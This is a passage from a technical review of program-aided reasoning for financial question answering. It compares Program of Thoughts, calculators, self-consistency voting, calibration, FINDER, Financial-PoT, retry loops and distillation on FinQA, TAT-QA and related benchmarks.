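Unlike written reasoning, a PoT program is code with named variables and short steps, and an interpreter does the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues tested versions without some of these features. In one, they replaced the variable names with `a`, `b` and `c`. In another, the model wrote a single equation, which for the shares question would be something like `(713*42 - 762*42) / (762*42)`. This second version removes the variable names as well as the steps.

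| Codex, method | GSM8K (%) | FinQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7 | 25.6 |
| Written reasoning | 63.1 | 40.4 |
| Single equation, run by the interpreter | 45.8 | 58.9 |
| Program with meaningless names | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Full PoT program | 71.6 | 64.5 |

On FinQA the single equation scores only 5.6 points below PoT, so it keeps about 18 of the 24 points that PoT gains over written reasoning, without the steps or the names. The single equation and the direct answer are both one line with no visible steps, and they differ mainly in whether the model does the arithmetic itself. Having an interpreter do the arithmetic raises the score from 25.6 percent for the direct answer to 58.9 percent for the equation.

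In the GSM8K column, by contrast, the single equation scores 17 points below written reasoning, and splitting the work into steps matters far more. This makes sense because school maths problems tend to need several steps with small numbers, while most FinQA programs have only one or two steps but use awkward numbers. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that half the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8.

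To test the effect of awkward numbers, Gao and colleagues built a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6 to 23.1 percent with written reasoning, but only from 72.0 to 61.2 percent with PAL. They then compared the written reasoning for 25 pairs of easy and hard questions and found it nearly identical in 16, so the model usually had the right plan but got the arithmetic wrong.

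Generating code helped little without an interpreter to run it. When Gao and colleagues had the model write the Python and then state the result itself, it scored 23.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 19.7 percent when it answered directly.

Meaningful variable names matter less on FinQA than on GSM8K. Removing them lowered the score by 2.9 points on FinQA, or about 33 questions, and by 11.4 points on GSM8K. The FinQA drop may not mean much, because Chen and colleagues also found that with only two worked examples in the prompt, the choice of examples could change the score by as much as seven points. The GSM8K drop is more convincing because Gao and colleagues found a similar one, from 71.8 to 59.0 percent. When they kept the meaningless names but added a comment explaining each line, the score rose to 69.0 percent. So the model seems to need some reminder of what each number stands for,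 and a comment works nearly as well as a name.

### The missing calculator

If most of the gain comes from the arithmetic, a model that reasons in ordinary language might get most of it by having a calculator redo the sums. Chen and colleagues tried this on the maths datasets, where it helped only slightly. On GSM8K, for example, it raised Codex's accuracy from 63.1 to 65.4 percent. They attribute the small gain to the rigid software that looks for calculations in the text, which misses many of them. They did not report the calculator's results on the three financial datasets.

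This gap is unfortunate because a calculator should help most in finance. The numbers in GSM8K are small, and there are few arithmetic errors to correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of written reasoning on FinQA mainly to miscalculation with large numbers. Without the calculator's score, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from writing a program and how much from not having the model do the arithmetic.

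Tan and colleagues made the comparison in 2025. In their method, the model first answers with written reasoning. A second prompt asks it to extract the equations from that reasoning, using only numbers, brackets and the four basic operations. Python evaluates the equations, and a final prompt returns the results to the model, which writes its answer. They tested the method on 717 TAT-QA questions and 883 FinQA questions with two unnamed models, an open one with 70 billion parameters and a stronger closed one.

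| Method | TAT-QA, open model (%) | TAT-QA, closed model (%) | FinQA, open model (%) | FinQA, closed model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 72.8 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 74.0 |
| Program | 81.2 | 92.1 | 70.2 | 71.6 |
| Written reasoning and calculator | 83.4 | 90.2 | 72.0 | 75.0 |

The calculator did better than the program in three of the four columns, but mostly by about two points, which is too little to show which is better. Still, the calculator clearly provided most of the program's benefit. The extra prompts probably don't explain this, because when Tan and colleagues had the models criticise and revise their written reasoning without a calculator, the answers got slightly worse on average.

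On TAT-QA, the open model's written reasoning got 86.9 percent of whole-number answers right but only 61.2 percent of decimal ones, while its programs got 82.7 and 79.9 percent. Programs did somewhat worse where the arithmetic was easy and much better where it was hard, as one would expect if their main benefit is accurate calculation.

A calculator also avoids the safety problem, since it can evaluate an equation without running arbitrary code. But the answer is somewhat harder to check than a program's, because the model again writes it as text and could ignore the corrected sums.

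### Voting over forty programs

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so one way to improve it is to ask many times and take the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this for written reasoning. Its premise is that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to end at the same answer, while wrong ones scatter. With $m$ samples giving answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method picks

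$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. With programs, the vote is over the results, so two programs that look nothing alike count together if they return the same number.

Chen and colleagues sampled 40 programs for each question. The gains on the financial datasets were small:

| Codex | One program (%) | Vote over 40 (%) | Gain (points) |
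|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 80.0 | 8.4 |
| FinQA | 64.5 | 68.1 | 3.6 |
| ConvFinQA | 64.6 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| TAT-QA | 69.0 | 70.2 | 1.2 |

PAL gained about as much on GSM8K, rising from 72.0 to 80.4 percent with 40 samples.

Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers are widely scattered, the right answer will nearly always win the vote. The interpreter already removes random arithmetic slips, a common source of scattered answers. Many of the remaining mistakes come from confusing features of the page, such as two rows with similar names or a column for the wrong year, and samples are likely to repeat them. Chen and colleagues found that misread figures were the most common error in the 198 failed TAT-QA programs they examined.

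Voting selects the model's most frequent answer, so it helps only if that answer is right. Suppose 60 percent of the programs sampled for the Garmin question use the 2004 option value instead of the 2005 one and return −662.7, while the other 40 percent return the gold answer, −399.7. A single program would be right 40 percent of the time. With 40 programs, −662.7 would win a majority about 87 percent of the time and −399.7 only about 7 percent, with ties making up the rest. More samples would make the right answer even less likely to win.

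### Agreement as a sign of a right answer

Even if voting doesn't correct many errors, agreement among the programs might help locate them. A company could accept answers on which all the programs agree and send the rest to a person. This works only if answers are more likely to be correct when the programs agree.

In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) tested this for PAL-style programs. They sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when seven of its ten answers agree, and similarly at other levels. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

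Programs were better calibrated than written reasoning in 15 of the 20 combinations of four models and five datasets, including all ten with OpenAI models but only five of the ten with Meta's Llama 2 models. With GPT-3.5 on the harder version of GSM8K, for example, the calibration error was 0.13 for written reasoning and 0.05 for programs. Kabra and colleagues suggest that programs agree with one another more reliably because code leaves less room for variation than prose.

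But samples can also agree just because the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, is low. When Kabra and colleagues lowered it from 0.7 to 0.1 for the larger Llama 2 model, the calibration error of its programs on the harder GSM8K rose from 0.03 to 0.38. The model was now repeating itself whether it was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4 for their votes, which may have limited the variety among the 40 programs.

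The evidence from finance is less encouraging, though it comes from written reasoning rather than programs. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had three small open models answer about 6,100 FinQA questions. Each model then answered eight more times every question it had gotten wrong and a random sample of those it had gotten right, and Wang weighted the results to represent the full set. When all eight new answers agreed with the first, the answer was still wrong 15 to 23 percent of the time, depending on the model. Voting can't correct these errors, which made up about 62 percent of all errors for Qwen3-8B, 44 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 13 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

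Wang also sorted the unanimous errors by type. In 27 to 38 percent of them, the model's reasoning left out at least one figure that the gold program uses. In another 38 to 53 percent, it had all the right figures but reached the wrong value through a wrong operation or an arithmetic slip, and an interpreter would fix only the slips.

Stronger models also have this problem. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 a sample of 200 FinQA questions in many altered versions, such as reworded, translated or padded with irrelevant text. Of the 327 wrong answers, 271 had high agreement across the versions. Across all four of their datasets, 78 percent of such errors were the same wrong answer every time. The two models also shared 159 of these consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as independent mistakes would produce, so having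 different models vote would not help much. Some of the FinQA cases may be mistakes in the gold answers, since a correct model would also give the same answer each time.

Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve settings, but the correlation is never above 0.6. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more concentrated, which leaves less disagreement for a vote to use.

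The encouraging results for programs may not carry over to financial reports. Kabra and colleagues used maths problems that are a few sentences long and contain little besides the figures needed, while a page of an annual report often has last year's figure beside the one needed.

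## FINDER and Financial-PoT: extracting the figures before writing the code

Chen and colleagues sorted 198 failed Program of Thoughts programs on TAT-QA and found that 47 percent used a wrong figure, 33 percent used a wrong formula and 15 percent did both. They judged the remaining 5 percent to be correct after all. The model had chosen the figures and written the formula in one pass, so an obvious remedy is to find the figures first and write the code afterwards. Two systems, FINDER and Financial-PoT, do this in different ways.

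### How FINDER picks out the facts

*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINDER. A small model, Google's open FLAN-T5 Large with 780 million parameters, reads the question, the text and the table and writes out the facts needed to answer the question. GPT-4 then writes Python from those facts. The number of facts varies with the question, whereas FinQANet always keeps three.

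To catch miscopied or invented facts, FINDER replaces each sentence FLAN-T5 generates with the most similar sentence on the page. It uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning, and picks the page sentence whose vector is closest in direction to that of the generated sentence. If FLAN-T5 wrote that Garmin's average option value in 2005 was $9.84, FINDER should retrieve the real row, which gives $9.48. It might retrieve the wrong row, since neighbouring rows often have similar wording, but that row would still come from the page.

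A table row turned into a sentence contains the figures for every year, so GPT-4 still has to choose the right year's figure after the matching. In one worked example, the facts for a question about 2001 revenues also include a figure for 2000.

Khatuya and colleagues trained FLAN-T5 with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Training took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They report training only 0.59 million parameters, compared with 355 million for APOLLO's retriever. This reduces the computation needed for training, but all 780 million parameters still run for every question.

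The FINDER paper judges retrievers by the length of the facts they extract and how similar those facts are to the gold facts. On FinQA, FLAN-T5's facts averaged 89 words, against 107 for APOLLO's retriever and 60 for the gold facts. Mistral-7B, which is about nine times the size of FLAN-T5, did worse because it added extra lines and reworded the facts. The paper doesn't report recall, the share of needed facts found, so its results can't be compared directly with FinQANet's recall of 89.66 percent.

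### Choosing the worked examples

FINDER also chooses the worked examples in GPT-4's prompt separately for each question, whereas plain Program of Thoughts uses the same ones every time. To build the pool of candidates, Khatuya and colleagues turned the training questions into vectors with Sentence-BERT and grouped them into 50 clusters, such as those about growth rates or return on investment. They took the question nearest the centre of each cluster, so the candidates cover different kinds of calculation.

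A *policy*, a network that gives each candidate a probability, then learns which examples help with which questions. For a training question $p_i$ the policy draws a set of examples $e_i$, GPT-4 writes a program with those examples in its prompt, and the interpreter runs it. The reward $R$ is 1 if the result matches the gold answer and −1 if it does not. Training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that give the highest average reward:

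$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{e_i \sim \pi_\theta(e_i \mid p_i)}\big[R(\mathrm{exec}(\text{GPT-4}(e_i, p_i)))\big]$$

This average has no formula, so Khatuya and colleagues estimate it from samples with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes a choice more probable after a reward and less probable after a penalty. They adapted the scheme from PromptPG, an earlier system in which the model stated the answer itself. They run a program instead, so a good example doesn't lose credit because GPT-4 made an arithmetic mistake.

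When FINDER answers a new question, the prompt contains four examples, with the highest-scoring one last, next to the question.

### How much FINDER gains, and from what

FINDER scored 75.32 percent on FinQA's test questions and 81.95 percent on ConvFinQA. The second figure is for ConvFinQA's development set, because the test set accepts only programs in the DSL. Khatuya and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed:

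| System | FinQA (%) | ConvFinQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with plain Program of Thoughts, rerun | 69.38 | 74.77 |
| APOLLO | 71.07 | 78.76 |
| FINDER with the same examples for every question | 71.84 | 78.62 |
| FINDER with random candidates instead of clusters | 72.53 | 79.57 |
| FINDER with Mistral-7B as retriever | 72.88 | 80.81 |
| FINDER with APOLLO's retriever | 72.97 | 80.67 |
| FINDER with two examples from the policy and the two most similar | 72.97 | 80.29 |
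| FINDER with the examples in reverse order | 74.10 | 80.76 |
| FINDER | 75.32 | 81.95 |

The abstract claims a 5.98 percent improvement on FinQA over APOLLO, the previous best system. This is a relative gain. The scores are 71.07 and 75.32, a difference of 4.25 percentage points. The other claimed gains are also relative. The 8.56 percent gain over plain Program of Thoughts is 5.94 points, and the ConvFinQA gains of 4.05 and 9.60 percent are 3.19 and 7.18 points.

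The baseline for the 8.56 percent improvement is also in doubt. Chen and colleagues published 74.0 percent for GPT-4 with plain Program of Thoughts, but Khatuya and colleagues got 69.38 percent when they reran it. Against the published score, FINDER leads by only 1.3 points, or about 15 questions. Khatuya and colleagues couldn't trace the difference because the original repository has the model outputs for other versions of the method but not for GPT-4 on FinQA. The rerun is probably the fairer baseline, since the same group ran both systems. But the two runs of Program of Thoughts differ by nearly five points, which is as large as most of the gains that papers in this field report.

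Extraction seems to account for less than half of FINDER's gain, which suggests that misreading isn't the main problem. With fixed examples, FINDER scored 71.84 percent, 2.5 points above plain Program of Thoughts, and most of that increase is presumably due to the extracted facts. Choosing the examples for each question added another 3.5 points. This split is rough because the ablations don't include a version that uses chosen examples with the whole page instead of the extracted facts.

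Extraction clearly helps in some cases. One question asks for the borrowing under a term loan, 3,500, as a percentage of the debt due after 2016. Given the whole page, GPT-4 added 2,014, 150, 175 and 2,756 to get 5,095. The correct total is 3,081, which excludes the 2,014. That figure is probably not an amount of money. Accountants print a long dash where nothing is due, the Unicode number of that dash is 2014, and a faulty conversion of the page would replace the dash with its number. FINDER's program left out the 2,014, while APOLLO's retriever passed it on and missed the 150.

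FINDER's score depended less on the choice of language model than one might expect. It scored 73.06 percent with GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4, which is higher than GPT-4 scored with plain Program of Thoughts in the rerun, and 74.89 percent with Gemini 2.0.

Compared with FinQANet, FINDER improved most on the questions where FinQANet was weakest:

| Type of FinQA question | FinQANet (%) | FINDER (%) |
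|---|---|---|
| Needs only the table | 67.38 | 81.02 |
| Needs only the text | 54.86 | 68.26 |
| Needs both | 43.80 | 63.29 |
| Gold program has one step | 67.61 | 80.58 |
| Gold program has two steps | 59.08 | 72.61 |
| Gold program has more than two steps | 22.78 | 52.38 |
| Gold program uses a constant | 43.88 | 54.76 |

The score on long programs more than doubled, although FINDER still gets nearly half of them wrong. The smallest gain was on programs that use a constant, where the model still has to identify that the question needs one.

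Khatuya and colleagues reviewed 100 of FINDER's errors on FinQA. They attributed 9 percent to the retriever, 7 percent to the gold answer or the question, and the rest to logical errors. If the retriever causes 9 percent of all FINDER's errors on FinQA, a perfect retriever would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points.

The 84 percent for logic isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' 33 percent, though. With only these three categories, a program that takes the wrong year from a correctly retrieved row has to count as a logical error. One of the printed examples asks for the difference between two tax rates, and FINDER's answer of 21.3 counts as a logical error because the gold answer is 0.213. Under the definitions used here, that is at most a scale error.

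### Financial-PoT: list the variables, then write the code

FINDER trains a separate model to find the facts. Financial-PoT, introduced in *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a single model and splits its work into two phases.

In the first phase the model reads the financial statements and the list of indicators to calculate. It writes down each variable with its value, converting expressions such as "10 billion" into plain numbers, and describes each formula in ordinary language. In the second phase it turns this list into Python, which an interpreter runs. If the code crashes, or a check finds a missing or invalid result, the model gets another try:

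$$C^{(t+1)} = M_{code}(C^{(t)}, E^{(t)}, S)$$

Here $C^{(t)}$ is the code from attempt $t$, $E^{(t)}$ is the error it produced, and $S$ is the list from the first phase. $M_{code}$ is the model in its role as programmer. The loop runs at most three times. The model can't go back to the financial statements during a retry because they are not among the inputs. If the first phase copied a figure from the wrong row, every later attempt uses that figure.

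Zhao and colleagues tested the system on their own *Cognitive Complexity Benchmark*, which covers 95 annual reports, five years' worth from each of 19 Chinese makers of baijiu, a grain liquor. Software read the scanned pages and extracted six statements from each report: the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement, once for the whole group and once for the parent company alone. Most rows therefore appear twice with different figures, which makes reading harder.

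For each report, the model must produce the same 14 indicators. One, operating cash flow, is printed in the report. Eight need figures from a single statement, such as the current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities). Five need figures from both the income statement and the balance sheet, such as return on equity (profit divided by average shareholders' equity).

### Receivable days, step by step

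Accounts receivable are the amounts that customers owe a company for goods already delivered. *Receivable turnover days* measure how long customers take to pay, on average. The benchmark's formula is

$$\text{days} = \frac{365}{\text{revenue} \,/\, \text{average receivables}}$$

Revenue builds up over a year, while receivables are a balance on one date, so the formula uses the average of the balances at the start and end of the year. Suppose a company has revenue of 7.3 billion yuan, and its receivables grow from 100 million to 300 million yuan. (These numbers are invented to keep the sums simple.) The program might be:

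```python
revenue = 7_300_000_000
receivables_start = 100_000_000
receivables_end = 300_000_000
average_receivables = (receivables_start + receivables_end) / 2
turnover = revenue / average_receivables
ans = 365 / turnover
```

The average is 200 million, the turnover is 36.5 times a year, and the answer is 10 days. The model has to supply the constant 365 itself.

Several plausible mistakes give these results:

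| Mistake | Result | Error message |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the closing balance | 15 days | none |
| Uses last year's revenue, 5.84 billion | 12.5 days | none |
| Stops at the turnover and forgets the 365 | 36.5 | none |
| Takes revenue in units of 10,000 yuan and receivables in yuan | 100,000 days | none |
| Leaves the opening balance empty | no number | yes |
| Misspells a variable name | no number | yes |

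A retry loop reacts to the last two mistakes. It could also react to the 100,000-day result if it checked that results were within a sensible range. Zhao and colleagues mention a check for "logical inconsistencies" but don't define it. The first three mistakes produce believable results and raise no error.

In the benchmark, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got receivable days right for 37.9 percent of the reports with written reasoning and 68.4 percent with Financial-PoT. Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba, scored 35.8 and 67.4 percent, respectively.

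### Better on calculations, worse on look-ups

| Indicators | Method | Qwen3-235B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | GPT-oss-120B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in the report (1) | written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 88.4 | 92.6 |
| | Financial-PoT | 90.5 | 68.4 | 66.3 | 92.6 |
| From one statement (8) | written reasoning | 74.6 | 51.1 | 24.5 | 80.4 |
| | Financial-PoT | 79.7 | 60.4 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
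| From two statements (5) | written reasoning | 29.3 | 12.6 | 1.7 | 42.1 |
| | Financial-PoT | 42.7 | 26.5 | 2.1 | 59.8 |
| All 14 | written reasoning | 59.7 | 40.3 | 20.9 | 67.6 |
| | Financial-PoT | 67.3 | 48.9 | 27.0 | 72.6 |

Financial-PoT helped most with indicators that combine two statements, where it raised GPT-oss-120B from 42.1 to 59.8 percent. The gains of up to ten times on complex tasks reported in the abstract are relative to direct answers. On the indicators measured in days, Qwen3-235B scored 3.7 percent with direct answers, 18.9 percent with written reasoning and 35.3 percent with Financial-PoT, which is a little less than double its score with written reasoning.

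The smaller models got worse on plain look-ups. Qwen3-32B fell from 92.6 to 68.4 percent. This category contains only operating cash flow, so the model went from answering correctly on 88 reports to 65. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the overhead of generating code for a task that needs none, and suggest using programs only for complex questions and handling simple ones with a direct answer or written reasoning. Every extra stage also gives the model another chance to change the number, since it has to copy the figure into the list, possibly convert its unit, and copy it again into the code.

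But even the strongest model lost accuracy on some indicators that do need calculation. GPT-oss-120B fell from 55.8 to 40.0 percent on the quick ratio (current assets less inventory, divided by current liabilities) and from 61.1 to 47.4 percent on net profit growth. A rule based only on the amount of arithmetic would send these indicators to the program and reduce accuracy on them.

Qwen3-235B with Financial-PoT scored 3.2 percent on inventory days but 67.4 percent on receivable days, although the two formulas have the same form, with the cost of goods sold in place of revenue and inventory in place of receivables. The model could evidently find the figures, since it got gross margin, which requires the cost of goods sold, right for 89.5 percent of reports, and the quick ratio, which requires inventory, right for 81.1 percent. Complexity can't explain the low score, although Zhao and colleagues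 call such indicators "hyper-complex", because the formula for receivable days is equally complex. The models and the gold answers may use different definitions of inventory days. Checking a few failures by hand would probably settle this.

A larger problem with the whole comparison is that it changed three things at once. Written reasoning was a single pass, while in Financial-PoT the model first listed the variables, wrote code instead of doing the sums, and could try again after an error. Any of these might explain the gain on receivable days. Separating their effects would require testing at least a one-pass program, a version that lists the variables and then reasons in words, and Financial-PoT without retries. Zhao and colleagues report none of these tests.

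Earlier results suggest that a good part of the gain comes from having an interpreter do the arithmetic, as it did when Tan and colleagues added a calculator to written reasoning. Results on the quick ratio suggest that the list of variables also helps, at least for some models. Qwen3-235B scored 49.5 percent on that ratio with written reasoning and 81.1 percent with Financial-PoT, although the arithmetic is only one subtraction and one division. Zhao and colleagues think that naming the variables kept the model from leaving out the step of subtracting inventory.

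### What a retry can fix

Retries can help only with failures that the system notices, and how common these are varies a lot. *FinLFQA* (2025) examined 150 long answers, with code, that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to financial questions. In 22 percent of the cases the code would not run, and in 20 percent the model made mistakes in extracting figures or calculating with them.

Crashes are rarer on shorter questions. In *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs for 250 finance questions, each with a known formula and its inputs given in the text. The programs were right on 228 questions, returned a wrong number without an error on 18, and gave no number on the other 4. Repairing every crash would therefore fix at most 4 of the 22 failures.

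The best test of retries comes from a neighbouring field. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, 30 questions to answer by writing Python that fetches data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Each question ran three times under each condition, which makes 90 runs per condition. In three of the conditions the model also received a description of the dataset:

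| Condition | Programs that ran | Exactly right | Silently wrong, among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 23 of 69 |
| Up to three attempts, with error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 21 of 90 |
| Up to three attempts, without error messages | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 18 of 87 |

In the last condition, the system resent the original request after a failure without telling the model that anything had gone wrong. Both kinds of retry ended at 76.7 percent, so the error messages had no detectable effect on accuracy, although they may have helped fix the last few programs that wouldn't run. With only 30 different questions, Necula can't rule out a difference of about 12 points in either direction.

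The retries probably helped less than the table suggests. The first attempt used the same prompt in all three conditions, so it should have succeeded about equally often. But it produced 55 correct answers in the condition that retried with error messages, 59 in the one that retried without them, and 46 in the one with no retries, so some of the last condition's deficit was bad luck. Retries added 14 of the 69 correct answers with error messages and 10 of the 69 without. That is a gain of 11 to 16 percentage points, rather than the 26 points between the conditions.

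After retries, about one in five of the programs that ran still gave a wrong answer without raising an error, typically because the unit or the form of the result was wrong. The data were statistical tables rather than company reports, but the retry loop in Financial-PoT can miss the same kind of error because it also starts only when something visibly fails.

Asking the model to check its own answer might catch some silent errors, but it also spoils correct answers. In *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a general instruction to verify led the model to fix 8.1 percent of the requirements its first answer had missed and break 6.7 percent of those it had met. Most answers contain more correct material than incorrect, so checking can do net harm even though it fixes at a slightly higher rate than it breaks. If the first answer meets 75 percent of the requirements, checking fixes about 2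 percent of all requirements and breaks about 5 percent. At these rates, checking helps only if the first answer meets fewer than about 55 percent. A method that first decides whether an answer needs repair did better, fixing 14.6 percent of the missed requirements and breaking 2.1 percent of the met ones.

Another approach is to write the checks in advance. VerifiQuant, a system by Ko and colleagues, lists each formula's required inputs, limits on their values and known ambiguities, such as whether a rate of 6 means 6 percent. In one test, the researchers changed a stock's earlier price to $2.50, which made the weekly gain 6,500 percent. Ordinary programs reported that gain, but VerifiQuant stopped because its rule for that formula flags any price change above 200 percent.

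Ko and colleagues built 80 questions that had no valid numerical answer because of a missing input, an impossible value or something similar. Generated programs still returned a number on 48.8 percent of them. Describing the checks in the prompt reduced this to 27.5 percent, and VerifiQuant reduced it to 10.4 percent. But VerifiQuant answered only 84 percent of the 250 ordinary questions. It also can't detect a wrong figure that lies within the limits, so it would accept last year's revenue in the receivable days program, just as Python would.

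### FinAgent-RAG: going back to the documents

The loop in Financial-PoT never goes back to the report. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) adds that step in a system called FinAgent-RAG. The system splits a question into smaller ones, such as one about operating expenses in 2018 and another about those in 2020, and searches for passages on each. A language model then answers with written reasoning or a Python program, which can be repaired up to twice if it fails. A verifier checks that the passages are sufficient, the arithmetic is right and the sources agree. If the answer fails, the system rewrites the smaller questions and searches again, for up to three rounds.

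Shu and colleagues trained the retriever on passages that were wrong for each question in ways that matter in finance. These passages covered the right item in the wrong year, a similar item in the right year, the wrong company or division, or a part instead of the whole. This method extends APOLLO's idea of training on wrong facts that contain numbers. It raised the share of needed passages that appeared in the retriever's top five from 72.63 to 82.34 percent.

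With DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, FinAgent-RAG scored 76.81 percent execution accuracy and 73.58 percent program accuracy on FinQA. A simpler system that also searched three times, but without programs or the trained retriever, reached 67.83 percent execution accuracy. Limiting FinAgent-RAG to one round lowered its execution accuracy to 71.47 percent, so going back to the documents added about five points. FinAgent-RAG averaged 5.8 model calls per question.

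The verifier accepted many wrong answers. In the first round it accepted 72.4 percent of answers, and 81.3 percent of those were correct. Over all three rounds, about 20 of every 100 questions ended with a wrong answer that the verifier had accepted, which accounts for most of the system's roughly 23 errors per 100 questions.

The scores warrant caution. Program accuracy is hard to interpret for a system that writes Python, and Shu and colleagues report a program accuracy of 69.87 percent even for a version that writes no programs. Their estimates of how much programs help also conflict. One table gives 73.14 percent for the system with written reasoning only, and another gives 68.74 percent for what appears to be the same setup. Adding programs and letting the system choose between them and written reasoning therefore raises the score by either 3.7 or 8.1 points, depending on the table.

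The error analysis doesn't fit FinQA either. Shu and colleagues attribute 77 of the 266 remaining errors to questions whose evidence is spread over several tables or documents, but every FinQA question is about a single page with at most one table.

The search raises the biggest doubt. FinAgent-RAG isn't given the right page and has to find its evidence among 52,847 passages from all the companies in FinQA. Many FinQA questions don't name the company, including the Garmin question and one that Shu and colleagues use as an illustration, which asks only for the percentage change in the provision for income taxes from 2018 to 2019. Hundreds of companies report that item, and the paper describes no step in the search that works out which company the question means.

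## Training on programs that were run and checked

FINDER runs programs during training to learn which worked examples to put in a prompt. Running and checking programs can also train the model that writes them. The model writes one or more programs for a training question, an interpreter runs them, and a script compares each result with the gold answer. A program whose result matches becomes a training example, or it earns a reward that makes the model more likely to write similar programs.

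This requires only the answer to each training question, which is much cheaper to collect than a gold program. It also fixes a flaw in how FinQANet and its successors learned. Their training pushed the generator towards the annotator's exact sequence of tokens, so it treated any other correct program as a mistake. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the long-term debt question, whose gold program converts billions to millions before it divides. Dividing first gives the same 0.81:

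`divide(3794, 4.7), divide(#0, const_1000)`

Checking the answer accepts both programs.

### A student that overtook its teacher

*Distillation* means training a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, distilled Python programs for TAT-QA. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, and the student was the 7-billion-parameter version.

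For each training question, the teacher saw the table, the paragraphs and TAT-QA's gold derivation. Dong and colleagues instructed it to use the derivation only as a hint, take every figure from the report, and print the answer with its scale. They kept a program only if it ran and its answer and scale both matched the gold ones exactly. Programs for 5,190 of the 6,603 training questions passed. The student then learned to write these programs without seeing the derivations, so it does not need them for new questions.

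The teacher had failed on the remaining 1,413 questions. The student tried each of them five times, at a higher temperature so that the attempts would differ, and solved 979. Dong and colleagues added the programs that solved them to the training set and trained the student again. Its score on the test questions rose from 84.72 to 87.00 percent, a gain of about 19 questions. A version of the student that adapted fewer parts of the network solved 781 of the 1,413 and scored 85.08 percent after retraining.

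The main outside comparison is with the model from *TAT-LLM* (2024), which explicitly extracts the figures and then writes an equation.

| System | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 46.33 |
| Teacher | 69.55 |
| Teacher, given the gold derivation | 78.46 |
| TAT-LLM, best version | 82.67 |
| Student after one round | 84.72 |
| Student after two rounds | 87.00 |

The student outscored a teacher ten times its size, even when the teacher was given the derivation. The derivation contains the figures and the formula, so the teacher could go wrong mainly on the scale and form of the answer, yet it still missed more than a fifth of the questions. The student had trained on thousands of examples of the form TAT-QA expects, and its errors in scale alone fell from 122 before training to 22. Much of its lead therefore probably comes from learning the dataset's conventions, which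 would help less on a different set of reports.

Dong and colleagues dropped every test question without a derivation, which left 831 of TAT-QA's 1,669 test questions, so the 87.00 percent is not comparable with scores on the full set. However, they also scored TAT-LLM on the same 831 questions.

A bigger gap is the lack of an identical student trained on written reasoning or on bare answers. Any training on 5,190 examples in the right format would probably have raised the untrained student's 46.33 percent a good deal, so we can't tell how much of the gain is due to programs. Comparing with TAT-LLM doesn't fill the gap, because TAT-LLM also has an external program evaluate its equations. Its 4.3-point deficit must come from something other than arithmetic.

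### Rewards instead of a filter

Dong and colleagues' filter discards the programs that fail. *Reinforcement learning* uses them too, by making a model less likely to repeat what failed. Sun and colleagues used it in APOLLO in 2022. After ordinary training on gold programs, APOLLO's generator sampled a program for each question, ran it and received a reward $R$:

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the program does not run} \\ -1 & \text{if it runs but gives the wrong answer} \\ +1 & \text{if it gives the right answer} \end{cases}$$

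The training then adjusted the generator's parameters using the gradient

$$\nabla L \approx -R \, \nabla \sum_t \log p(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the program and $p(w_t)$ is the probability the generator gave it. Because training reduces the loss $L$, a reward of +1 makes every token in the program more probable, and a negative reward makes them all less probable, twice as strongly if the program did not run. Both versions of the debt program earn +1.

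Changes to the generator's training improved APOLLO's result on FinQA by roughly one point, but rewards alone account for only 0.4 points of that, or about five questions. The rest came when Sun and colleagues also added rewritten gold programs to the training data, for example with the two arguments of an addition swapped. The generator had already been trained on a gold program for every training question, so it probably had little left to learn from the rewards.

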